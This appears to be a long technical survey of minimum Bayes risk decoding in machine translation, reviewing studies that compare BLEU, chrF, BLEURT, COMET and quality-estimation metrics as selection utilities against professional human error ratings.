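The models had 375 million parameters and were trained on about 57 million sentence pairs. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues followed Eikema and Aziz in leaving out label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little probability for every word in the vocabulary and so makes random samples worse. Leaving it out lowered BLEU by about half a point. The test texts came from WMT's 2021 competition, which supplied two human translations for each direction. One served as the reference, and the raters received the other as if it were another system's output.

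For each source sentence, the model drew 1,000 samples, and the program compared them all with one another. The utilities were add-one sentence BLEU, chrF, two versions of BLEURT, and YiSi. YiSi represents words as vectors from a language model, so a near-synonym earns partial credit, but like BLEU it matches output words with reference words. The baseline was beam search with a width of 4.

Nine professional translators, four for German output and five for English, annotated the translations with MQM and saw each sentence in its document.

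Two of the three pitfalls mentioned earlier should make the selected translations score badly against a real reference. These are a model that is a poor stand-in for human translators, and bad pseudo-references that make the utility misjudge candidates. But with every utility and in both directions, the selected translations scored higher than beam search on the metric used to select them. The third pitfall, a utility that overrates unusual candidates, shows up only in the human ratings.

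### Ratings for BLEU and chrF selection

These are the results for English–German. Lower is better in the last column.

| Translation | BLEU | chrF | YiSi | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 62.5 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| Selected by BLEU | 34.7 | 62.5 | 85.4 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| Selected by chrF | 34.2 | 64.1 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| Selected by YiSi | 34.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
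| Selected by BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 60.0 | 84.3 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| Selected by BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 57.7 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 0.388 |

Selecting by BLEU raised BLEU by 0.4 points and lowered the error score by 0.175, or about 9%. That is equivalent to 35 fewer major errors per thousand sentences, counting five points per major error. Selecting by chrF raised chrF by 1.6 points but also raised the error score by 0.109, equivalent to 22 more major errors per thousand sentences.

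The German–English output had far fewer errors to begin with:

| Translation | BLEU | chrF | YiSi | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 33.1 | 61.2 | 84.1 | 75.2 | 0.345 |
| Selected by BLEU | 33.3 | 61.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 0.323 |
| Selected by chrF | 32.5 | 62.2 | 84.2 | 75.3 | 0.380 |
| Selected by YiSi | 32.6 | 60.8 | 84.4 | 75.1 | 0.307 |
| Selected by BLEURT v0.1 | 28.2 | 58.5 | 82.9 | 77.3 | 0.302 |
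| Selected by BLEURT v0.2 | 28.4 | 58.2 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 0.272 |
| Second human translation | 29.5 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 | 0.447 |

BLEU selection again did slightly better than beam search, by the equivalent of four or five major errors in a thousand sentences, and chrF selection did slightly worse, by the equivalent of seven. YiSi selection, which did worst in German, beat beam search here. The human translation came last because it contained critical errors, as Freitag, Grangier and colleagues confirmed when they checked the ratings.

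The BLEU gain shows no sign of being inflated when compared with differences between systems on the same English–German test set. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) published professional MQM ratings of the competing systems in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, and Freitag, Grangier and colleagues computed BLEU for three of them. Edinburgh's system had 38.0 BLEU and 1.51 error points, an anonymous online system had 41.4 and 1.46, and Facebook's had 42.0 and 1.05. Between the lowest and highest BLEU scores, each additional point went with about 0.12 fewer error points. At that rate, a gain of 0.4 BLEU should have removed about 0.05 error points, but BLEU selection removed more than three times as many. The rate is very rough because it is based on only three systems, and the online system doesn't fit it well.

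Selecting translations by chrF raised the chrF score in both translation directions, but the raters did not find fewer errors in either. Length could be part of the reason. Müller and Sennrich had found that selecting by chrF in its usual setting favors translations that are too long, and an extra word can easily be an error.

### How certain the differences are

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues tested which results were significantly better than beam search at p = 0.001. In English–German, both BLEURT selections and the human translation were significantly better, but BLEU selection was not. No German–English result met this threshold.

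A threshold of 0.001 is strict, so an unmarked improvement could still be significant at the usual level of 0.05. The marks apply only to improvements, so a translation significantly worse than beam search would also have no mark.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the unmarked results are. A difference has to be about 3.3 standard errors to reach p = 0.001. The drop of 0.369 for BLEURT v0.2 reached that level, so its standard error was at most about 0.11. If the other comparisons were no noisier, the drop for BLEU selection was at least 1.6 standard errors, the rise for chrF selection at least 1.0, and the rise for YiSi selection at least 3.7. On this estimate, YiSi selection almost certainly made the German translations worse. BLEU selection may well have improved them, but the evidence is weak. The result for chrF could easily be chance.

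Another set of figures supports that reading. Freitag (2022), in *A journey of MT research*, presented the same English–German experiment in a lecture, with identical automatic scores but different human ones:

| Translation | MQM in the paper | MQM in the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 2.392 |
| Selected by BLEU | 1.855 | 1.992 |
| Selected by chrF | 2.139 | 2.214 |
| Selected by YiSi | 2.445 | 2.842 |
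| Selected by BLEURT v0.2 | 1.661 | 1.562 |
| Second human translation | 0.388 | 0.338 |

Freitag gave no reason for the difference. Since the automatic scores match, the translations were presumably the same, and either the ratings or the way of averaging them changed. BLEU selection beats beam search in both columns and YiSi selection loses to it in both, but chrF selection loses in the paper and wins in the lecture. The safest conclusion about English–German is that a gain of 1.6 chrF points came with no dependable change in quality.

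Other metrics would have been little help to a researcher without human ratings. With BLEU selection, BLEURT v0.2 fell by 1.1 points even though the raters found fewer errors. With YiSi selection, BLEURT v0.2 didn't change, BLEU fell by 0.1 and chrF rose by 0.3, but the raters found a fifth more error points.

Accuracy at ranking ordinary systems would not have helped to choose a utility either. In the 2021 shared task, which covered three language pairs, Freitag and colleagues checked how often each metric put two machine systems in the same order as the professional raters. On news, BLEU agreed with the raters on 74.1% of pairs, chrF on 74.5% and that year's version of BLEURT on 75.3%. These figures are nearly equal, yet the three metrics produced very different translations when used as utilities. The gap was large only when the comparison also included human translations, where BLEU and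 chrF fell to about 62% and BLEURT to 71.8%. Human translations use wording that machine output seldom contains, and a utility has to score such wording reliably when it is used to choose from 1,000 samples.

### BLEU selection stays close to beam search

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues also measured how much the versions differed by computing BLEU between pairs of translations. Used this way, BLEU indicates shared wording rather than quality. The table compares each English–German version with the beam-search output and gives the average log-probability that the model assigned to each version.

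| Translation | Overlap with beam search (BLEU) | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | −11.5 |
| Selected by BLEU | 77.0 | −11.2 |
| Selected by YiSi | 71.9 | −11.4 |
| Selected by chrF | 69.8 | −13.2 |
| Edinburgh's system | 62.1 | – |
| Facebook's system | 56.9 | – |
| Selected by BLEURT v0.1 | 50.6 | −18.7 |
| Selected by BLEURT v0.2 | 39.8 | −24.4 |
| Second human translation | 33.9 | −38.0 |

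Switching from beam search to BLEU selection changed the wording less than switching to another team's system would have. The BLEU-selected output was slightly more probable than the beam-search output. That can happen because beam search doesn't examine every possible translation, and this one also corrected the probability for length.

A lexical utility favours the wording that recurs most often in the samples. The model also assigns that wording the highest probability, so selection and beam search produce much the same sentence. The actual system behaved like the small worked example given earlier when it translated the sentence about the outbreak that came *mit Ansage*. According to Freitag, selection by BLEU, chrF or YiSi returned the beam-search translation, "with announcement". BLEURT selection returned "as announced", which is closer to the human translators' "predictably" and "on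 cue".

This closeness to beam search limits how much BLEU selection can help or harm. With 1,000 candidates to choose from, it gained less than half a BLEU point, because beam search had already found most of the wording that scores well on BLEU. It could also do little harm, because the statistical model presented earlier measures gains from the average sample, and most of the possible score inflation lies between that average and the beam search output. chrF selection moved a little further from beam search and gained more on its own metric, without a matching gain in quality.

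### Falling BLEU and fewer errors

BLEURT selection changed the scores far more. With version 0.2, English–German BLEU fell by 8.9 points and chrF by 4.8, yet the error score also fell, by 18%. At the rough rate computed above, losing 8.9 BLEU points would be expected to add about one error point per sentence, but the raters found 0.37 fewer. With version 0.1, BLEU fell by 5.1 points and the error score by 23%. In German–English, version 0.2 lowered BLEU by 4.7 points and the error score by 21%, though this result was not marked as significant.

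The numbers of major errors show where the German improved:

| Type of major error | Beam search | Selected by BLEURT v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology unsuited to the context | 151 | 98 |
| Mistranslation | 70 | 58 |
| Awkward style | 66 | 46 |
| Omission | 18 | 7 |

In German–English, mistranslations fell from 33 to 23 and awkward passages from 10 to 5. The counts cover only the most frequent categories in which the two outputs differed, so they don't add up to a total.

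BLEU can fall while errors become rarer, partly because of the word sequences it counts. Freitag listed the four-word sequences that Facebook's German output most often shared with the reference, counting punctuation marks as words. The most common, with 28 matches, was *sagte er* ("he said") between a comma and a full stop. A form of "added that" had eight matches. A system gets such matches by keeping the sentence structure of the source and choosing frequent words, so a freer translation loses them even when it is correct.

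Freitag gave two more examples that don't involve selection. When a second model rewrote machine translations to sound more natural, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 30.7 and the average human rating went from 4.64 to 4.63. When a team steered a system towards more natural target text, BLEU fell from 44.6 to 41.5 and the rating rose slightly, from 4.67 to 4.72.

Although selecting translations by BLEURT improved their quality, BLEURT's own score isn't trustworthy after selection. BLEURT v0.2 gave its selected German translations 79.0 and the second human translation 75.6, but the raters counted more than four times as many error points in the selected translations as in the human one. The score rose partly because the translations improved and partly because selection favoured translations that BLEURT overrates. In later experiments with learned metrics, human ratings did not always improve.

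### A weaker model

The gain in human ratings depended on the translation model. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a model of 93 million parameters, about a quarter of the original size. To save money, they replaced MQM with the simpler Scalar Quality Metric and had three professional translators rate the translations.

| Model and method | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Rating (0–6) |
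|---|---|---|---|
| Large, beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Large, selected by BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| Small, beam search | 32.2 | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Small, selected by BLEURT | 21.8 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

For the small model, selection raised BLEURT by 0.8 points, but the rating fell by 0.76, almost five times the difference between the two models' beam-search outputs. A researcher relying on BLEURT would have reported a small improvement. The BLEURT gain was informative because it was far smaller than the large model's 7.4 points, but nobody could have known in advance how large a gain had to be to indicate better quality.

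BLEU fell in both cases, by 8.9 points where the translations improved and by 10.4 where they became much worse. So a researcher can't tell from a fall in BLEU alone whether the translations got worse or were just worded differently.

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues also combined the two models. The BLEURT score was 76.2 when the large model supplied the candidates and the small one the pseudo-references, and 73.0 when the roles were reversed. Judged by BLEURT, good candidates therefore mattered more than good pseudo-references, but no human rated these outputs.

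The number of pseudo-references also mattered less. Cutting them from 1,000 to 5 reduced the work per sentence from a million computations to 5,000, and English–German output still scored far above beam search on BLEURT. Tromble and colleagues had found the opposite in their statistical systems, where using fewer pseudo-references removed much of the gain and using fewer candidates removed hardly any. Their candidates were the most probable translations, which tend to resemble one another, and their utility counted n-grams, whose frequencies can only be estimated well from many translations. Either difference could explain the contrast.

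When the same samples served as both candidates and references, 8 were enough to beat beam search on BLEURT in English–German, and 13 in German–English. Keeping samples at random worked better than keeping the most probable ones. BLEURT was still rising at 1,000 samples, so a larger pool would probably have raised it further. The raters saw only output from the full pools, so it is unknown whether the translations would also have kept improving. When discussing these curves in the lecture, Freitag warned that average BLEURT scores hide a lot.

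### Selection without pseudo-references

Quality estimation (QE) was attractive because it avoids comparing samples with each other, which takes a lot of compute. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues tried the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE on the large model's English–German samples. These had been the best QE metrics in the two most recent WMT comparisons.

| Translation | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Rating (0–6) |
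|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| Selected by COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 39.8 | 4.05 |
| Selected by COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 63.1 | 3.44 |

Both selections raised the score on the metric used to choose the translations but lowered the professional translators' ratings. The 2021 version lowered the ratings more, and its result appears in the earlier account of Goodhart's law.

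Translations selected by the 2020 version also scored higher than beam search on the 2021 version, and vice versa. A researcher who selected with one version and used the other as a held-out metric would have seen a gain either way, while the raters saw a loss. This is a real example of the shared error in the earlier model. BLEURT, which compares the output with a human reference, fell sharply for both selections and would have correctly indicated a loss. But its scores didn't reflect the size of that loss, because it scored the output with the lower human rating much higher than the other.

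MBR with BLEURT used the same samples, including the bad ones, without such a collapse. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues suggest that MBR avoided it by protecting against outliers.

### Selecting with a human reference

The test set has two human translations, which WMT labels C and D, so Freitag, Grangier and colleagues could also measure how much a selection adapts to a particular reference. They picked the sample with the highest BLEURT v0.2 score against one human translation and then scored it against both. On the scale used here, the earlier score of 79.0 would be 0.790.

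| English–German sample selected with | Score against C | Score against D |
|---|---|---|
| Reference C | 0.827 | 0.774 |
| Reference D | 0.779 | 0.828 |
| Both references | 0.810 | 0.815 |
| The model's own samples (MBR) | 0.790 | 0.789 |

Samples selected with reference C scored 0.053 lower against reference D than against C, and samples selected with D lost almost as much when scored against C. Beam search scored 0.716 against C. Selecting with C raised that score by 0.111, but selecting with D raised it by only 0.063, so about 43% of the gain on C depended on using the same reference for selection and scoring.

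MBR scored 0.790 against C and 0.789 against D, nearly the same, as expected, because neither reference had influenced its choice. Surprisingly, it beat selection with the other human translation, which scored 0.779 on C and 0.774 on D. One translator's text contains many personal choices, and a candidate can be selected because it happens to share them. Averaging over 1,000 pseudo-references evens out such choices, even though most of the pseudo-references are worse translations than the human one. When BLEURT ranked all 1,000 samples against C, the median rank was 8 for the MBR choice and 18 for the sample selected with D. In the worst 5% of sentences, the MBR choice ranked 105th or lower, and the sample selected with D ranked 327th or lower.

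This experiment used BLEURT throughout. BLEU and chrF depend more directly on the exact words of the reference, so translations selected with them against one human reference would probably lose more of their gain when scored against another.

### BLEU selection in the 2022 shared task

Professional translators rated BLEU-selected output again the following year, in WMT's annual comparison of metrics. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) wanted translations that would be hard for metrics to judge, so they added output selected by BLEU, BLEURT and COMET to the systems in that year's translation competition. They drew 256 samples per sentence from a model of the same general type, trained only on WMT's bilingual data. They chose not to use the strongest system available because they hoped to see new kinds of errors. The texts were news, social media,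 e-commerce and conversations.

| MQM error points | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by BLEU | 0.96 | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| Selected by COMET | 1.08 | 2.10 | 2.87 |
| Selected by BLEURT | 1.11 | – | 2.51 |
| Best competing system | 0.79 | 1.37 | 2.47 |
| Best human translation | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

In English–German, BLEU selection ranked ahead of BLEURT selection, reversing the previous year's order. BLEU selection also came second among all machine outputs in English–German and English–Russian, behind one commercial system. In Chinese–English it came eighth of fourteen, while BLEURT selection came second.

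A weak model probably does not explain BLEURT's poor result in German. The earlier experiment with a small model showed that BLEURT selection needs good samples, but the samples here were good enough for BLEU selection to beat nearly every competitor. The type of text seems to have mattered. In English–German, BLEURT selection had the fewest errors of the three on e-commerce texts (0.72 against 0.82 for BLEU) and the most on the other three types. In English–Russian, BLEU selection did better than COMET selection on news and social media, but worse on e-commerce and conversations.

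The raters may also account for some of these differences. For English–German and Chinese–English, one translator annotated each segment. For English–Russian, each of four annotators handled a single type of text, so differences between text types may partly reflect differences between annotators.

The shared task also can't show how much selection improved the translations, because the raters saw no beam-search output from the same model. BLEU selection may have done well in German because it picked better translations or because the model was already good. The task included no output selected by chrF, so the experiment on the 2021 news texts is the main human evidence on chrF.

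BLEU worked well as a utility in German but poorly as an evaluation metric in the same task. Across the English–German machine systems, its correlation with the MQM scores was 0.179, compared with 0.346 for chrF and 0.719 for BLEURT. In evaluation, BLEU compares systems with different styles against a single human translation, which favours systems whose wording happens to resemble that translation. In MBR decoding, BLEU compares samples from one model against 256 translations by that same model, so it mostly measures how typical each sample is, and a good model's typical translations are usually decent.

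## 2022 to 2023: learned metrics as the target, and the errors they miss

If BLEU and chrF rate single sentences poorly, the obvious remedy is to select translations with a metric that agrees better with human ratings. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) compared metrics with the professional ratings from WMT's 2022 competition. Averaged over three language pairs and four kinds of text, the rank correlation for single segments was 0.150 for BLEU, 0.176 for chrF and 0.321 for COMET. At these correlations, COMET ordered two translations as the professionals did about 66% of the time, and BLEU about 58%.

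Under the normal model described earlier, those figures correspond to an *r* of roughly 0.23 for BLEU and 0.48 for COMET. Selecting from 128 candidates would then raise quality by 0.6 standard deviations with BLEU and by 1.3 with COMET. That is a strong reason to switch to COMET, although less than a quarter of the gain in its score would reflect better translations.

### A wider test of selection by learned metrics

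Freitag and colleagues had found fewer errors in translations selected by BLEURT. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested the same idea more broadly, with over 150 combinations of candidates, metrics and selection rules for each of four data sets. Two of the models, for English–German and English–Russian, were large and came from the team that won WMT's 2019 news competition. The other two, for English–German and English–French, were small and were trained on just over 200,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks.

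The experiment compared four ways to choose a translation:

- take the candidate with the highest score on one QE metric, such as COMET-QE
- add up four QE metrics and the model's log-probability, with weights that MERT tunes on separate data to maximise COMET or another reference-based metric
- use MBR decoding with BLEU, BLEURT or COMET
- make a shortlist with the weighted sum, then apply MBR decoding to it

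The QE methods chose from 200 candidates and MBR from 50, because MBR compares every pair. These are the MBR results for the large English–German model, with BLEURT and COMET multiplied by 100:

| Translation | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 63.9 | 73.8 | 58.0 |
| Selected by BLEU | 34.9 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 56.8 |
| Selected by BLEURT | 32.9 | 62.3 | 76.5 | 60.5 |
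| Selected by COMET | 33.0 | 62.7 | 74.8 | 63.6 |

BLEU selection did worse than beam search on every metric, including BLEU. Selecting with either learned metric raised that metric's score most, but also raised the other's. With the small German model, however, BLEU selection scored 29.3 BLEU against 29.1 for beam search, and COMET selection scored slightly higher, at 29.4. The small model probably left more plain mistakes to correct, as Shen and colleagues' weak system had.

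Professional translators then rated 300 sentences per language pair on a scale from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). They saw only translations selected using COMET or COMET-QE.

| Translation | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
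| Weighted sum tuned to COMET | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Weighted sum, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |
| Human reference | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

For the small models, every method except COMET-QE alone was significantly better than beam search. For the large ones, only the two-stage method was significantly better, and only in Russian. In French, every method except COMET-QE alone scored above the human reference.

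Other translators marked errors in the large models' output. In Russian, MBR with COMET cut major errors from 239 to 182 and critical ones from 49 to 40. In German, it raised the COMET score by 5.6 points, but the rating hardly changed and major errors rose from 139 to 161. The weighted sum gained slightly less on COMET and had only 109 major errors. It used the same five tuned weights for every sentence, which may have limited how much it could raise the score through COMET's mistakes.

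The danger is clearest when COMET-QE alone selects the translations. In all four data sets, its choices scored higher on COMET than beam search output but got lower ratings, though in one the rating difference was only 0.01. Two of the Russian outputs had nearly the same COMET score, 62.4 for MBR and 62.1 for COMET-QE, but ratings of 3.66 and 3.25. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* warns of "metric overfitting" when researchers evaluate a system with the metric that selected its output, or with a similar one. COMET is similar to COMET-QE, so it was a poor check on the translations COMET-QE chose.

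The raters saw no BLEU-selected output, so this study doesn't show whether people prefer COMET selection to BLEU selection. *RMBR* (2022) provides some evidence from a smaller study. Three annotators ranked four translations of each of 500 German–English sentences from transcribed talks. The translations were chosen from beam-search lists of 30, and COMET selection came first.

### Wrong numbers and names

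An average rating can improve while one kind of error becomes more common. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR to look for such errors. When a metric is the utility function, MBR selects the translations that the metric favours from a large pool, so any kind of error that the metric tends to penalise too lightly should appear unusually often in the output.

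They trained German–English models in both directions and drew 100 samples per sentence, which served as both candidates and pseudo-references. Reading the output, they noticed wrong numbers and names in the COMET selections. One German sentence describes a musician called Green leaving a band in 1970. Most of the samples had the year right, as did the chrF++ selection, but the COMET selection changed it to 1980. In another sentence, the COMET selection changed the name of the Algerian president Tebboune to "Tebboene".

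To measure this at scale, Amrhein and Sennrich wrote rules that extract the numbers from the source and the translation, and computed an F-score for the overlap. For names of people, they used language software and compared each translation with the human reference. They tested a 2020 version of COMET trained on direct assessment and a 2021 version trained on MQM.

| Translation | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
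|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| Selected by chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| Selected by BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| Selected by COMET 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Selected by COMET 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The rules raise false alarms, for instance when a translator turns "3 pm" into "15:00", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand every number the rules flagged in the MBR output. False alarms made up about 3% of numbers for every utility. Real errors made up 4.4% for BLEU, 4.6% for chrF++, 7.2% for COMET 2020 and 16.6% for COMET 2021, which was trained on more careful human evaluation than COMET 2020.

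Beam search made fewer errors in numbers than selection with any of the utilities, so part of the problem lies in the candidate pool. Random samples contain mistakes that beam search seldom makes, and selection with every utility kept some of them.

A metric may also score numbers wrongly because the samples it uses as references are poor. To separate the two causes, Amrhein and Sennrich also picked the sample closest to the two human translations. For COMET 2021, the number score rose from 82.4 to 91.4 into English and from 77.1 to 86.0 into German, so poor pseudo-references explain much of its low score. For COMET 2020, real references made almost no difference (90.8 and 88.8). Its trouble with numbers is mostly a quality gap, as defined earlier, which a better translation model would not close.

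### How little a wrong digit costs

To measure the effect of each kind of mistake, Amrhein and Sennrich next took a human translation, changed one thing in it, and recorded how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. They added, removed or replaced a single digit in a number or a letter in a name, or swapped the whole number or name, and made the same changes to randomly chosen nouns for comparison.

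| Average fall in score | Numbers | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET 2020 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| BLEU | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.05 |
| chrF++ | 1.32 | 2.31 | 1.41 |

The metrics use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. Damaging a noun lowered COMET six times as much as damaging a number. BLEU fell more for the number because most samples contain the same one, so changing it nearly always loses a match, whereas a noun often has synonyms and may not have matched to begin with.

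Replacing one digit with another lowered the COMET score by 0.024 for translations into English and 0.011 for translations into German. Swapping one good human translation for another changed a sentence's score by 0.111 on average, up or down. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore outscore a correct one if its phrasing scores slightly higher.

This also explains why COMET can do well on simpler tests. In a test by Glushkova and colleagues, each translation is paired with a copy that contains one inserted error. COMET scored the correct version higher for 95.8% of the critical errors, compared with 90.8% for chrF and 79.3% for BLEU. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, even a tiny penalty for the error is enough to rank the correct one higher, but it usually isn't enough to decide the ranking among 100 different sentences.

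Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers and names to its 640,000 training examples. They lowered the human ratings of these damaged copies by a fixed penalty. A penalty of 0.2 changed little. With a penalty of 0.8, damaging a number lowered the score more on average than damaging a noun, but replacing a digit still lowered it less than damaging a noun did.

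Selecting translations with the retrained COMET raised the score for numbers from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. For names, the score into German rose from 54.2 to 60.5, still below the scores from selecting with BLEU or chrF++. Raising the share of damaged examples above 10% didn't help. A suspected explanation is that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, in much the same way, and that later training can't easily undo this.

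The retrained versions agreed with human rankings of whole systems almost exactly as well as the original did, with an average change of at most 0.006. This standard way of testing a metric therefore barely revealed the weakness or its partial repair.

Newer metrics still have trouble with names. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) replaced names in the reference and kept the translation unchanged. When they changed only a few names, the translation scored higher against the corrupted reference than against the original in 38% of segments with xCOMET-XXL and 30% with MetricX-24-XXL. When they changed many names, the shares fell to 9% and 12%. These figures may be too high because the corrupted references may differ in more than the names. chrF rose by 43 points on average in the same test, which wrong names alone could hardly cause, and in a published example the wording around the name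 also changes.

### One hotel review for a third of the test set

Training a model against a learned metric can cause worse errors than using the metric to select translations, because training changes what the model produces. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan and colleagues refined ordinary translation models with one metric at a time, in six translation directions.

After training on BLEURT, the English–German model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and staff and contains the nonsense word *hilfehilfsbereit* (roughly "helphelpful"). Another 386 sentences got a version that differs by one capital letter. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Beam search with the large English–German model in the previous year's study, by comparison,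 averaged 0.74 on the same version of BLEURT.

Yan and colleagues trace the review to two causes, both necessary. The translation data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and BLEURT failed to penalise them, perhaps because its training data derives from the same kind of corpus. Minimum risk training reinforces the error because it rewards a correct translation for only one source sentence, but rewards a sentence that scores well against any reference for every source sentence. All the training examples therefore push the model towards that same output.

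How far the training went wrong depended on the language pair. The table gives the change in each score at the point where BLEURT was highest. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Model trained on BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
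| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

Yan and colleagues found that the two models whose BLEURT scores rose most had stopped translating. Training on BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, failed in five of the six directions, and one German–English model began repeating "Mallorca!". Training on COMET didn't cause a collapse, though BLEU fell in every direction. Training on BLEU changed almost nothing, since the researchers had already used BLEU to choose their starting models.

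Two changes stopped the model from producing hotel reviews. The first was to keep part of the ordinary training objective, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the human translation. With 40% to 60% of the weight on that objective, BLEU held steady and the learned metrics rose. The second was to train on BLEURT together with either COMET or BERTScore, a metric that compares word representations. With either combination, the output was again as varied as the human references, in which almost every sentence is different. Nobody rated the repaired models' translations, so the evidence that they are better than before comes only from metrics.

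### What overlap catches and what it rewards

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a test for comparing the two kinds of metric across many types of error. Each of its 36,476 examples, which cover 146 language pairs, contains a good translation and a worse one. Glushkova and colleagues ran BLEU, chrF and COMET on it. A metric scores 1 if it always prefers the good translation, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it always prefers the worse one.

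| Error in the worse translation | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Omitted content | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Wrong language | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Mistranslation | −0.30 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| More specific than the source | −0.84 | −0.70 | 0.27 |
| Less specific than the source | −0.86 | −0.59 | 0.08 |
| Conflict with real-world knowledge | −0.91 | −0.31 | 0.20 |

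The lexical metrics are good at catching errors that add foreign or surplus words, but very bad at catching wrong translations that stay close to the reference. In one example, the source is a German question about *Brühe*, the liquid used for soup. The reference has "stock", and the two candidates have "vegetable stock" and "penny stock". BLEU gives both the same score because each adds one word to the reference. chrF scores "penny stock" slightly higher because "penny" is shorter. COMET also takes the source as input, so it at least has the information needed to rank them correctly.

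Common wording is a good guide where only one rendering is right, as with a year or a surname, but it misleads when the model repeats a literal mistake such as "with announcement". A learned metric has to accept many phrasings of the same meaning, and it also tolerates some changes to details that must not vary. Its failures are harder to notice, because a reader without the source can often tell that a literal translation is awkward but has no way to tell that a fluent sentence contains the wrong year.

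*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports that translations chosen using any of the metrics tested, lexical or learned, scored relatively better on that metric than on the others. Two variants of MBR showed the same pattern.

Amrhein and colleagues recommend combining metrics because different metrics have different weaknesses. Glushkova and colleagues tried an average with 93% of the weight on COMET and the rest on BLEU and chrF. In the test with single inserted errors, accuracy rose from 93.7% to 95.1%, while the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.321 to 0.317. Retraining COMET with marks on the words that differ from the reference raised accuracy to 96.2% and the correlation to 0.334. These tests measure how well metrics score finished translations, whereas Kovacs and colleagues later had people judge translations that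 a combination of metrics had selected.

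## 2024 to 2025: is a different metric a safe check?

By 2023 the usual advice was to evaluate MBR output with a different metric from the one used to select it. In 2024 Kovacs and colleagues at Google pointed out that nobody had tested whether this was enough. They selected translations with 17 metrics separately, scored them on a wide range of metrics, and had raters mark the errors in some of the translations.

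### Selection by BLEU, chrF and TER

Kovacs and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model released in 2023, with five example translations and drew 128 samples per sentence. They covered 14 language pairs. Four were German and Chinese to and from English, tested on WMT texts from 2023. The other ten were from English into languages such as Hungarian and Igbo, tested on FLORES-200, a multilingual test set. The baseline was greedy search.

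These are averages over all 14 pairs. BLEU here is sentence-level BLEU, so selection and evaluation use the same function. Lower scores are better for TER and MetricX.

| Selected by | BLEU | chrF | TER | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy search) | 26.4 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 1.58 |
| BLEU | 27.1 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 1.61 |
| chrF | 25.8 | 58.6 | 65.1 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 1.54 |
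| TER | 25.6 | 55.7 | 59.7 | 84.7 | 76.7 | 1.74 |

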